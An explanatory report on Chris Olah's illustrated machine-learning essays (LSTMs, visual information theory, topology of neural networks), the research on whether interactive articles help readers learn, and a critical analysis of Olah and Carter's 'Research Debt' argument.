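# Chris Olah's blog and his case for explanation as research

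## The blog and two of its essays, on LSTM networks and information theory

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher and one of the founders of Anthropic, an AI company. Between 2014 and 2017 he published illustrated essays on his personal website that explain how neural networks work, and people read them millions of times. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, with settings determined by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Olah mostly explained other people's work. In 2017 he and Shan Carter, a colleague at Google, argued that this kind of explanation is itself research, because a field that explains its ideas badly accumulates what they called research debt. Distill, an online journal of clear, interactive machine-learning articles, ran from 2016 to 2021 and grew out of the same belief. The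 argument rests primarily on the essays, which were Olah's best evidence that explanation could be serious work.

Olah has no degree. He left the University of Toronto to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom the police had accused of making bombs and who was acquitted. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to work on their own projects outside university, and spent about a year of it on 3D printers. He moved to neural networks through Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on them and ran a seminar series in Toronto to practise for it. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalled that Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. A talk at Google led to an internship that lasted two years. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the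 post that made the hallucinatory "DeepDream" images famous, still lists him as an intern in June 2015, two months before his most-read essay. He later led a research team at OpenAI, and now describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand.

The blog covered the networks then in use for images and language, the calculus behind training, and ways to visualize data with hundreds of dimensions. A few posts were on unrelated subjects, such as fan fiction. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah wrote that his real goal with the visualizations was to understand the internal operations of deep neural networks. He wanted to understand them because a network can learn to recognize images far better than any program people write directly, yet nobody quite knows how it identifies a dog as a beagle, as he explained in *Understanding the inner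 workings of neural networks* (2018).

By March 2017 the articles had more than two million reads, and most had taken Olah between 50 and 200 hours each to write. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was very plausibly the best in the world at the two combined. He made the drawings for people in the field and regarded them as a contribution to machine learning itself, not as popular science.

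### Why experts explain badly

In the same interview, Olah says that people who know a subject extremely well often put great effort into explanations that others cannot follow. When readers complain, the experts revise, and the text gets worse, though the experts find it perfectly clear. He hypothesizes that experts have two advantages over their readers when they reread the text. They memorized the terms long ago and need no working memory for them, whereas a newcomer has seven or so slots (Olah's figure, with the caveat that he is no psychologist) and soon fills them. They also already know why the idea is worth the effort. Adding detail in response to complaints gives newcomers more to hold in working memory and still doesn't tell them why the idea is worth the effort.

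Most of the remedies Olah listed reduce the load on memory. Diagrams spread the parts of an idea out in space, so that the reader can look instead of remembering. Annotations on equations and reminders in the margin also help the reader keep track. Writers can check whether the text needs each technical term, and they can order the material to reduce what he called long-distance interdependencies, where a sentence depends on something from many pages back. He did not mean that writers should simplify by dropping the hard part of an idea. He had less advice for writers who have no clear way of thinking about their topic, though his own method was to stay annoyed with his understanding until it felt right.

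He offered no experiment to support this account, which came six years after the essays. The essays can illustrate it, but their popularity cannot confirm it, since millions of people may read a text because its subject is in demand.

### "Understanding LSTM Networks"

Olah posted *Understanding LSTM Networks* on 27 August 2015, when its subject was in demand. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It is a type of recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. At step t, the network takes in an item x_t, such as a word, along with its own previous output h_(t−1), and produces a new output h_t.

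Olah starts with the problem that the LSTM solves. To guess the last word of "the clouds are in the sky", a program needs only the words just before it. In "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", the nearby words show that the name of a language is coming, but to tell which language, the program needs the word "France", which may be much earlier in the text. A plain recurrent network could in principle carry that information across the gap, but in practice, as the gap grows, training fails to find settings that do so. Olah explains this before introducing any part of the LSTM, which gives readers the motivation he would later say experts forget to supply.

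Olah then shows the whole diagram at once, advising readers not to worry about the details yet, and uses it to teach his drawing conventions. A line carries a vector, which is a list of numbers. A pink circle stands for an operation on the numbers one by one, such as addition, and a yellow box stands for a layer whose settings come from training. Where lines merge, two lists join end to end, and where a line forks, both branches carry a copy. These five new conventions take up a large share of anyone's seven slots in working memory, but they are worth learning because the walk-through that follows uses the same diagram and symbols throughout.

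The main part is the cell state, drawn as a straight line along the top of the diagram. Olah compares it to a conveyor belt. A list of numbers, C_t, travels down the whole chain of steps and goes through only a few simple operations. "Gates" control what is added to the list and what is removed. Each gate has a layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every entry in a list, then multiplies each entry by its number, so 0 blocks an entry and 1 lets it through unchanged. Olah then explains the gates one at a time.

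The forget gate comes first. It looks at h_(t−1) and x_t and produces f_t, the share of each old number to keep. In symbols, f_t = σ(W_f · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and W_f and b_f are settings from training. Olah's example is a network that predicts the next word. Its cell state might include the gender of the current subject, so as to get the pronouns right, and when a new subject appears the network should drop the old gender. The input gate has the same form and produces i_t, which fixes how far to update each entry. A separate layer proposes the new values themselves, C̃_t, each between −1 and 1. The update puts these pieces together:

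C_t = f_t × C_(t−1) + i_t × C̃_t

Here is the update for a single entry of the cell state, using numbers invented for this report. The old value is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.25, the input gate is 0.9 and the proposed value is −0.5. The network keeps 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 of the old value and adds 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, so the new value is −0.25. If the forget gate were 1 and the input gate 0, the old 0.8 would pass through unchanged for as many steps as the gates kept those values, which is the behavior the essay compares to a conveyor belt.

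The output gate comes last and produces o_t. The network then outputs h_t = o_t × tanh(C_t), a filtered copy of the cell state, where tanh squeezes the values into the range from −1 to 1. After processing a subject, a language model might output whether it is singular or plural, in case a verb follows. Olah admits that the equations look "pretty intimidating", and readers who first see them all in one block have to work out what six or seven symbols mean at once. He instead explains what each symbol does before introducing the next.

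Olah had practised the explanation in two seminar series he taught, and in the acknowledgments he thanks the participants for their patience. He also thanks Kyunghyun Cho for correspondence about the diagrams. Cho was the first author of the 2014 paper that introduced the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. If Olah is right that experts cannot see where their own writing overloads a reader, the seminars probably mattered as much as the diagrams, because he could try the explanation on people who did not know the terms.

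Olah introduces the variants after he has explained the standard design. In one of them, the gates also take the cell state as input. Another ties the forget and input gates together, so that the network writes a new value only where it erases an old one. The gated recurrent unit goes further and merges the cell state with the output. Olah then reports that one comparison of the popular variants found them all about the same.

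The essay's largest omission is how the networks learn. Olah cites work from 1991 and 1994 for the "fundamental reasons" why plain recurrent networks fail over long gaps, but does not explain those reasons. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factors are mostly below one, the signal from fifty words later has nearly vanished by the time it reaches "France". Along the cell state, the factor is mainly the forget gate, so a gate that stays near 1 lets the signal back through almost intact. The essay leaves out this backward path and describes the conveyor belt only as carrying information forwards. The gender example is also a supposition, since Olah writes that the cell state "might" include gender and shows no trained network in which it does.

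The opening and close of the LSTM essay are out of date. In 2015 Olah wrote that almost all the exciting results with recurrent networks came from LSTMs. He also reported a common opinion among researchers that the next big step was attention, a method that lets a network pick out what to look at from a larger collection of information. That opinion was sound, but he described attention as an addition to recurrent networks. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, kept attention and dropped the recurrence. In *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a Chinese-language profile of Olah, Jay (2026) describes the LSTM as central to language processing before the Transformer. The essay's account of the gates remains as accurate as ever, but its reasons for caring about LSTMs have aged, and Olah had fewer remedies for problems with that half of an explanation.

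*Understanding LSTM Networks* was widely read and cited, although no journal or conference ever reviewed it. Olah told 80,000 Hours that it had been read several million times, and Jay reports more than 3,600 citations on Google Scholar. A copy on Stanford University's website shows a count of 308 comments.

### "Visual Information Theory"

An LSTM is easy to draw because it has distinct parts. Information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can encode a message, is harder to draw. Its central quantity, entropy, usually appears as a formula with a logarithm, and students may use the formula for a long time before they see why the logarithm is there. In *Visual Information Theory*, posted on 14 October 2015, Olah instead introduces the formula late.

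His example is an imaginary friend, Bob, who only ever says "dog", "cat", "fish" and "bird", and who sends his words in binary at five dollars a bit. If every word gets a codeword of two bits, the average is two bits a word. But Bob mostly talks about dogs. Yao (2024), in *Visual Information Theory*, a reader's adaptation of the essay, gives the frequency of "dog" as 1/2 and of "bird" as 1/8, and the averages in the essay then require 1/4 for "cat" and 1/8 for "fish". Olah draws each word as a rectangle, with its probability as the height and the length of its codeword as the width. The total area is the average length of a message. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the rectangle for "dog" shrinks to half its width, those for "fish" and "bird" grow wider, and the area falls from 2 to 1.75:

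1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

Bob can't make all the codewords short. He sends them in an unbroken string, so no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one stops. Using 01 therefore rules out every longer codeword that starts with 01, which is a quarter of all possible codewords. A codeword of length L takes up 1/2^L of the possible codewords, and Olah treats this fraction as a price paid from a total budget of 1. Bob's four codewords take up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, and each fraction equals the frequency of its word.

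Olah then proves that the best way to split the budget is in proportion to frequency. With that split, making the codeword for a word *a* slightly shorter has a benefit of p(a), the frequency of the word, because that is how often the saving comes up. The extra budget needed is also p(a), because the budget a codeword uses falls exponentially with its length and so changes at a rate equal to its own size. The ratio of benefit to extra budget is therefore 1 for every word, and no small trade between words brings a gain. If a little budget, ε, is moved from *b* to *a*, the ratio for *a* drops below 1, to p(a)/(p(a) + ε), and the ratio for *b* rises above 1, to p(b)/(p(b) − ε), so moving the budget back brings a gain.

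An exponential changes at a rate equal to its own size only in base e, the base of natural logarithms, but binary codes use base 2. Olah switches to base e for the proof and admits in a footnote that he is "cheating a little". In base 2, every rate is multiplied by the same constant, so the comparison between words doesn't change.

Only now does the formula arrive. If a word with probability p(x) should cost p(x), and a codeword of length L costs 1/2^L, then the right length is log₂(1/p(x)). Averaging these lengths over all the words gives the entropy:

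H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The logarithm recovers a codeword's length from the fraction of possible codewords it rules out. Textbooks often write entropy as −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), but Olah keeps the longer form, Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), because the shorter one makes the derivation harder to see.

The method also works less well for the proof. Olah calls it the hardest part of the essay and tells readers they can skip it. Yao, who knew enough computer science to cut the introductory parts as common knowledge, admits to not having understood the proof and relies instead on one about Huffman coding, a standard method for building such codes. One reader's difficulty is weak evidence, but it fits Olah's later theory rather well. To follow the proof, a reader has to keep in mind two shapes for each word, a fixed budget, two rates of change and a new base for the exponential.

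Bob then marries Alice, who uses the same four words but prefers cats. Each has a code that averages 1.75 bits for their own messages. Alice's average rises to 2.25 bits if she uses Bob's code, and Bob's rises to 2.375 if he uses hers. If Alice's word frequencies are the same four fractions as Bob's in a different order, these averages determine which fraction belongs to which word, except that those for "fish" and "bird" could be swapped.

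| Word | Bob's frequency | Length in Bob's code | Alice's frequency | Length in Alice's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| fish | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| bird | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |

Bob's messages get longer in Alice's code because he says "dog" half the time, and it takes three bits there instead of one. That adds a full bit to his average, while shorter codewords for "cat" and "fish" save only 3/8 of a bit. Alice's favourite word, "cat", takes two bits in Bob's code, which adds just half a bit to her average. "Fish" adds another quarter of a bit, and "dog" saves a quarter.

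Cross-entropy is the average length of messages from one distribution, p, in a code built for another, q. It is usually written H(p, q), a notation Olah calls "horrible" because the same symbol already stands for joint entropy, the information in two variables together, and because it looks symmetric. The example of Bob and Alice shows that p and q can't be swapped. Olah instead writes H_q(p), with the distribution the code was built for in the subscript. His symbol is better, but readers will find the usual one in other books, and Yao's version of the essay adds the usual symbols back as notes.

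Each of Bob's frequencies is a power of one half, so the ideal codeword lengths are whole numbers of bits, which is not true of most distributions. For two events with probabilities of 71% and 29%, the ideal lengths are about 0.5 and 1.8 bits. Actual codewords must be a whole number of bits long, so a code for single events has to use one bit for each. Olah shows that a code for pairs of events needs about 1.8 bits a pair, or 0.9 an event, and that coding longer groups can bring the average as close as one likes to the entropy, which here is about 0.87 bits an event.

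The essay's order is less careful than its pictures. It opens with squares that show how often it rains in California and how often Olah wears a coat, then drops them for the whole story of Bob and Alice, until he needs two variables at once for joint entropy. Olah would later warn against such long-distance dependencies, and a digression on Simpson's paradox, a statistical puzzle he illustrates with kidney stones, makes this one longer. The pictures that follow are among his best, though. He draws the information in two variables as overlapping bars. The overlap is the information they share, and the part of one bar that sticks out is what someone who knows the other variable has yet to learn. Several identities that look arbitrary as equations can be read off the figure.

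Olah says he has only scratched the surface, and names error-correcting codes as something he left out. In his example, Bob's messages to California always arrive without errors. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) also covers noisy channels and the highest rate at which messages can be sent through one reliably, which was half of the theory's purpose. Olah describes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra length that comes from using the wrong code, as "like a distance" between distributions. The online notes *Information Theory* point out that it is not a true distance, because it differs with direction, as Bob's extra 0.625 bits and Alice's 0.5 show, and because going through a third distribution can give a smaller total than going directly.

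Machine learning routinely uses cross-entropy to score predictions in settings where nobody is sending a message. Olah writes that he was troubled by the lack of a principled reason for this. The best justification he found was a result by John Kelly that ties entropy to a gambler's winnings. It assumes that the gambler reinvests everything in each bet, and Olah did not find it completely convincing.

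## Animated and interactive figures, and the essay on topology

Olah posted *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* on 6 April 2014, more than a year before his essays on LSTMs and information theory. Unlike those essays, it has animated figures and puts forward claims and experiments of his own. He called it "a developing research project" and an experiment in doing research openly, and he invited readers to correct it.

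### A layer as a movement of space

A layer with two units turns each input into two numbers, so each input becomes a point on a plane, and the next layer moves that point. Olah studied networks this small because he could draw everything they do. In his first example, the network has to identify which of two curves a point belongs to. Without a hidden layer between input and output, a network can only divide the plane with a straight line. Olah draws the plane after a hidden layer has bent it, and there a straight line separates the curves, though the same boundary looks curved on the original plane.

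His main example is a tanh layer, which computes tanh(Wx + b) in three operations. Multiplying by the matrix W turns, stretches or slants the plane, adding b slides it, and applying tanh squeezes each coordinate. The animations show these operations happening gradually. In one, four hidden layers pull apart two slightly entangled spirals until a line can separate them. In another, the spirals are more tangled and the network fails. The motion lets readers see that the plane stretches and shrinks but never tears or folds. Before-and-after pictures would show only where the points ended up.

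Mathematicians call such a transformation a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and that another continuous transformation can undo it. Olah proves that a tanh layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs is a homeomorphism if the determinant of W is not zero, which means that W does not flatten the plane onto a line or a point. Each of the layer's three operations can then be undone continuously, so any number of such layers in a row can be too.

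### Why two units cannot separate a disc from a ring

In Olah's next example, one class is a disc of radius 1/3 and the other is a ring around it, between 2/3 and 1 from the center. He claims that a network of any depth needs at least one layer with three or more units to classify all these points correctly.

If every layer has two units and none of them flattens the plane, the layers together are a homeomorphism, so the ring still encloses the disc, however distorted both are. The network's last step draws a straight line that should separate the disc from the ring. A second line, parallel to the first and passing through any point of the disc, must also cross the ring. It therefore contains points of both classes, all on the same side of the network's line, so the classification fails.

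If some layer does flatten the plane, the ring still encloses the disc just before that layer. A line through a point of the disc in the direction of the flattening again crosses the ring, and the layer sends the whole line to a single point. A point of the disc and a point of the ring then have the same coordinates, so no later layer can separate them. Olah's own proof is four sentences long and leaves the argument about crossing lines to the reader.

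A third unit makes the problem trivial, because the network can lift the disc out of the plane and pass a flat sheet between the disc and the ring.

The theorem rules out a perfect score, but the two-unit network that Olah animated as it trained on the disc and ring still reached 80% accuracy. That number is hard to interpret, because he doesn't give the proportion of points in each class. If the points were spread evenly over both shapes, the ring would hold five sixths of them, and a program that always answered "ring" would score 83%. Olah recognized that a network can stretch the tangled part of the data so thin that few points land on the wrong side. He conceded that someone who only wants good accuracy might not care that the classes stay tangled, but he suspected that this kind of cheating would prove a dead end.

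He also wondered whether requiring the last layer to separate classes with a straight line was too strict. The nearest-neighbor method doesn't need a line, because it gives a point the most common label among the labeled points closest to it. Olah tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with networks that misread 1% of the test images. Replacing the last layer with nearest neighbors after training consistently cut the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Networks trained directly for nearest neighbors did much worse, with errors of 4% to 5% at best. Olah had put little effort into tuning these networks, and wrote that he still liked the idea aesthetically.

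### Linked rings, ReLU and folding

The proof covers tanh and similar activation functions, the functions a layer applies to each unit's number. Olah noted that it does not cover ReLU, one of the most common, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU sends many points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. That left open whether the limit applies to ReLU networks. Pandey (2023), in *Topological understanding of Neural Networks*, a review partly based on the essay, concluded that it does not.

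Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that the limit holds for ReLU too. Their main example has one more dimension, with two rings linked like a chain in space and a network with three units in every layer. Olah had also discussed linked shapes, and wrote that separating them takes a fourth dimension. The proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 or −1 for the two rings and 0 for any two curves that a flat plane can separate, so the network has to change it to 0.

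No layer can unlink the rings. Multiplying by a matrix that doesn't flatten space changes at most the sign of the linking number, and a matrix that does flatten space makes the rings collide. ReLU can make two numbers equal but never reverses their order. So if every point slides in a straight line from its position before ReLU to its position after, points from different rings can meet only at the end of the slide. If they meet there, the classification fails, and if they don't, the rings stay linked.

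The argument works for any continuous activation function that is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. It also works in other dimensions, and Ren and Lim cover the disc and ring with two units as one case. Olah excluded ReLU because of a gap in his method, and his claim was true for more networks than he had proved.

As he worded it, though, the claim covered every neural network, and that is false. What the animations never show is a fold, and some networks can fold. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, is enough when combined with ReLU:

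|x| = x + 2 × ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the second term is 0 and the result is 3. If x is −3, the second term is 6 and the result is again 3, so the negative half of the axis has folded onto the positive half. Ren and Lim show a two-unit network with skip connections separating a disc from a ring in this way. Activation functions that fall and then rise, such as GELU, can also fold, and attention can do so approximately.

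They also trained three-unit networks on 6,000 points from two thickened, linked rings, with 30 runs for each design and depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. With skip connections, at least one run reached 100% at every depth from three to eight layers, and the averages ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%. GELU networks had perfect runs at some depths but averaged only about 90% at moderate depths. Training may therefore fail to find the right answer even when a network can represent it.

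### A true theorem and a real network

Ren and Lim credit Olah with early intuitions about how networks untangle data. His picture led to a theorem that was correct for the networks it covered, and twelve years later others proved a more general one. The evidence that the picture explains the networks people actually use is much weaker.

Olah wrote that his tasks were hard only because the networks were so narrow. One extra dimension removes the obstacle, and practical networks usually have hundreds or thousands of units in a layer. Ren and Lim point out that wide networks may contain narrow layers, where the limit could matter. They also looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Deer and dogs appeared linked, and on that pair the best activation function that can fold beat the best one that can't by 1.2 percentage points. The gap was 0.1 points for frogs and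 ships, which mostly did not appear linked. But to detect the links they reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to three, and shapes can look linked in three dimensions without being linked in 3,072. They describe this evidence as correlational.

Olah kept trying to apply topology to real networks. In *Visualizing Representations*, he plotted the MNIST digits before and after they passed through a hidden layer of a hundred units. The digits are tangled together before the layer and much better separated after it. The plots come from a real trained network, but they show only the outcome, not what the hundred units respond to or how they produce the separation.

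In May 2025 Olah joined the online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a post based on his essay. He wrote that he had found topology useful in places, but after a decade "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it." He had gotten more from the ideas that concepts correspond to directions in the space of a network's numbers and that connected concepts form circuits. Another commenter argued that topology ignores too much, since telling a tabby cat from a tiger depends on scale. Topology also ignores direction, because a homeomorphism can bend straight lines. If Olah is right that networks store concepts as directions, topology leaves out the structure he needed to study.

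### Figures that readers can operate

Readers can only watch the animations in the topology essay, but Olah referred them to an interactive demonstration by another researcher, Andrej Karpathy. Six months later, Olah built his own interactive figures for *Visualizing MNIST* (2014). He credited Michael Nielsen, and especially Nielsen's notes on the interface designer Bret Victor, with persuading him to take interactive visualization seriously.

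Each MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. The first interactive figure shows two of these dimensions by plotting each image as a dot whose position depends on how dark two pixels are. Readers can hover over a dot to see the digit and click on a small image beside either axis to choose a different pixel. Some pairs separate many of the zeros from many of the nines, but no pair reveals most of the structure, and Olah concludes that nobody can understand images two pixels at a time. A reader who has tried a dozen pairs has some evidence for this beyond Olah's word.

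Later figures use all 784 dimensions. One method places the dots on the page so as to make this sum as small as possible:

C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

Here d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two images in the original space and dᵢⱼ is the distance between their dots. Olah compares the method to joining every pair of dots with a spring of length d*ᵢⱼ and letting go. Readers can watch the dots settle. In another layout, which joins each image to its nearest neighbors, they can find a single six among the zeros and see that it is so badly written that it looks like a zero.

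Interactive figures may also teach the people who build them. Distill (2018) gave the example of Gabriel Goh's article *Why Momentum Really Works*. Momentum is a training method in which each adjustment to a network carries over part of the previous one. Goh analyzed it through eigenvalues, numbers that here describe how sharply the error curves in different directions. To make a figure that computes, Goh had to make an informal way of thinking exact, and found that it was incomplete because momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in unexpected ways. This is the best argument for counting such figures as research, though it is one case, which the journal chose to advertise its own approach. Writing a proof or an ordinary program might have exposed the same gap.

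Some Distill articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun and change the code behind a figure. According to the same report, more than 6,000 readers opened one, only about 3% of those who viewed the articles. Opening a notebook meant leaving the article for code, so the other 97% may still have used the interactive figures. For a journal that hoped readers would go on to run new experiments, 6,000 may be a good result. But the *New York Times* had a similar problem with much simpler controls. In a talk quoted by The Mario Blog, the paper's Archie Tse said that "readers just want to scroll" and were missing content behind tabs and sliders.

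### Whether readers learn more

In the Distill review *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (2020), Hohman, Conlen and colleagues collected reasons why interactive articles should help readers. One is a lighter load on the reader's memory, which was also central to Olah's account of good explanation. They warned that few studies had tested whether the articles work. *ViviDoc* (2026), a paper on a system that generates interactive documents, nevertheless cites the review to support its statement that empirical studies "confirm" significant gains in comprehension.

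One early experiment did support interactive figures. Patel, Kuo and Wenzel (2018), in *Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?*, gave undergraduates a psychology article with images, videos or interactive simulations of the experimental tasks. The group with simulations did best on a test afterwards. The one-page abstract gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

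In a much larger trial, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025, *Thinking Like a Scientist*) randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive tutorial on AI, a PDF of the same tutorial without the interactive parts, or no tutorial. After adjusting for prior knowledge, the PDF group scored about one percentage point below the interactive group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.642). The group with no tutorial scored only about four points below the interactive group, also not a significant difference, so the short multiple-choice test may have been too crude to detect much learning.

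The abstract nevertheless reports that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy" and support greater transfer to other topics. The interactive group scored higher on questions about other topics than the people who read nothing, but not significantly higher than the people who read the PDF. Zhao and colleagues also counted it as transfer when a group did equally well on the topic it had studied and on the others. The language-model tutorial met that standard, although some scores on its own topic fell.

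Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the most favorable quantitative result in *Transformer Explainer*. They trace the rise of interactive articles on deep learning to Olah's 2014 posts. Their tool runs a small language model in the browser and lets readers change its input and settings. In the paper's 2026 version, 90 people who knew little about the subject spent up to 45 minutes studying either the tool, an illustrated blog post or a video, then took a seven-question quiz without the material. The tool's users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

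This is decent evidence that the tool works, but weaker evidence that interactivity helps. The tool also had its own text, animations and step-by-step guide, so the study can't show which feature helped. Cho and colleagues were testing their own product, and they excluded 38 of 128 participants, mainly for signs of not paying attention. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did but then did worse on the quiz, so readers' praise for an explanation may not mean they understood it.

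Nobody appears to have measured what readers learn from Olah's own essays. The closest substitute is probably the last study's blog post, which explains a language model with text and still diagrams, much as Olah explained the LSTM. The post did worse than the interactive tool. The study had no group that read a conventional paper or textbook chapter, and that comparison would matter most for judging Olah's work.

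## The argument of "Research Debt"

Olah stopped publishing deep-learning articles on his blog in March 2017, and in his farewell post he admitted that he had never been sure how much they counted. He had made some useful research contributions, he wrote, but he seemed to thrive at explaining other people's discoveries, and in a research field it was hard not to see that as second best. The worry had become acute about a year earlier. His work often "felt illegitimate in some way", and because he could not put the feeling aside, he looked for a justification and found it in the idea of research debt.

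An argument that someone builds to settle their own doubts needs careful checking, though many good arguments start that way. Olah had also asked around and found that other people who explained research felt the same insecurity and pressure to do something else. On the day of the farewell post, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in Google's announcement of the new journal, *Distill*, that the human side of science "isn't a minor side project". They made the full case two days later in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which Olah mostly wrote and Carter illustrated.

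### The mountain

Olah and Carter compare reaching the research level in a subject to climbing a mountain. Newcomers climb through earlier researchers' findings and add a stone of their own at the top, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. The peaks of mathematics are now so numerous and steep that no one can climb them all. Olah and Carter think much of the difficulty is unnecessary, though researchers tend to treat the climb as a rite of passage and its difficulty as a sign of how far the field has come. Outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks would be paths and staircases, and without them the climb is "a mountain of debt".

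"Research Debt" compares its subject to technical debt, the programmers' term for the later trouble caused by writing software the quick way. The LessWrong forum page *distillation and pedagogy*, which took up the idea, reproduces the essay's list of four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and everyone has to struggle with it. The second is undigested ideas, which stay rough because nobody has found the analogies and language that would make them easy. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which survive because they came first. Olah and Carter's examples are the convention that makes an object with extra electrons negative, and the number π, which some critics would replace with 2π. The symbol for cross-entropy that Olah called "horrible" in 2015 would also fit here. The last form is noise, the flood of papers with no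 easy way to filter or summarize them, and they think this is how experts mostly experience the debt.

A good writer can fix poor exposition, but an undigested idea needs someone to work out a better way of thinking about it. Olah and Carter add that some researchers have already done this in private but never published the result, because journals don't usually want it. They say good explanations often transform the idea, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

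### What hasty writing costs

The essay's most precise argument is about interpretive labor, the effort of getting an idea across. The explainer can do most of this work or leave it to the audience. But one explainer may have thousands of readers, and each of them has to do whatever work the explainer left undone.

Olah and Carter put the mathematics in a footnote that gives only how the costs grow. To make it concrete, suppose that each of N researchers spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding the work of each of the others. The total for the field is

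aN + bN(N − 1)

The amount of writing grows in proportion to the number of researchers, and the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of that number. As an invented example, suppose a hasty writer spends 10 hours on an explanation that takes each reader 5 hours to read, while a careful writer spends 40 hours on one that takes each reader 2.

| Researchers | Total hours, hasty writing | Total hours, careful writing |
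|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 240 |
| 11 | 660 | 660 |
| 100 | 50,500 | 23,800 |

With five researchers, careful writing takes more time than it saves. It breaks even at eleven, and at a hundred it saves more than half the hours. Olah and Carter also argue that the quality of explanations limits how large a field can grow before its members stop following each other's work and specialize. If each researcher in the example has 500 hours a year for writing and reading, the field can hold 99 hasty writers or 231 careful ones.

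The same figures show why researchers still don't write carefully. In a field of a hundred, one who switches from hasty to careful writing loses 30 hours, while the other 99 save 297 hours in total. So nobody gains by switching alone, even though everyone would gain if they all switched. Olah and Carter considered whether researchers explain badly on purpose, to make their work look difficult or to slow down competitors, and decided that this was not the main cause. In their experience, most good researchers don't find it worthwhile to take time away from getting results. The figures support this view, since the lost time is a reason to write hastily even for researchers with no bad motives.

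The model also assumes that everyone reads everyone else's work, which stops being true once people specialize. With the figures above, careful writing takes 30 extra hours and saves each reader 3, so a paper needs more than ten readers to save time overall. If only five people read it, writing and reading take 35 hours in total when the paper is written hastily and 50 when it is written carefully. The model therefore gives a strong reason to explain the LSTM well, but hardly any reason to polish every paper.

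The effort needed to understand a result also depends on who is being told and how. The mathematician William Thurston observed that colleagues in the same subfield can often explain the solution to a significant problem to each other in minutes, while a talk to the wider subfield takes an hour and the written version fills a 15- or 20-page paper. Part of what looks like debt in a paper may come from writing for people who are not present.

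Olah and Carter use Olah's blog as a real example. More than 100,000 people read the average post, so saving each of them one second saves "humanity 30 hours" (more exactly, just under 28). An article that took him between 50 and 200 hours therefore has to save each reader about 2 to 7 seconds to make up for the time spent writing it. For the LSTM essay, which has several million reads, a fraction of a second is enough. But the saving depends on what readers would have done otherwise. Someone who would have struggled through the original papers saves hours, while someone who would never have looked at the subject spends twenty minutes reading, perhaps usefully, but saves no time.

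A deeper problem with counting hours is that some of the struggle may be how people learn. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but he discovered what happens when one repeatedly takes the differences between successive cubes or higher powers. He believes that when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than if he had not found it for himself. Counting hours would classify the time he happily spent on this as debt. Olah and Carter can reply that nobody learns much from deciphering bad notation, which is surely right, but they give no way to tell useful struggle from the rest.

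### Valuable, skilled and new

Olah and Carter complain that the field does not see distillation as "a real research contribution". They defend this complaint by arguing, without distinguishing the three claims, that explanation is valuable, takes research skill, and produces new knowledge.

The cost model supports only the claim that explanation is valuable to researchers. That value doesn't make explanation research, since a faster computer also saves researchers many hours and isn't research.

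To support the claim about skill, Olah and Carter argue that a field can't hand distillation to non-experts, because refining ideas takes as much creativity and deep understanding as novel research. They give no evidence for this. Olah later described his own advantage as combining machine learning with drawing, so distillation may take a different mix of skills from novel research. Even if it does take research skill, that doesn't make it research, since reviewing a paper for a journal also takes research skill and the review is not research.

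Explanations that produce new knowledge count as research. Olah's topology essay qualifies because it contained a theorem of its own and led others to a more general one. The LSTM essay gave many readers their first clear understanding of the gates, but it added nothing to what specialists knew about them. Olah and Carter wrote only that good explanations "often" transform the idea, so their argument doesn't show that every good explanation is research.

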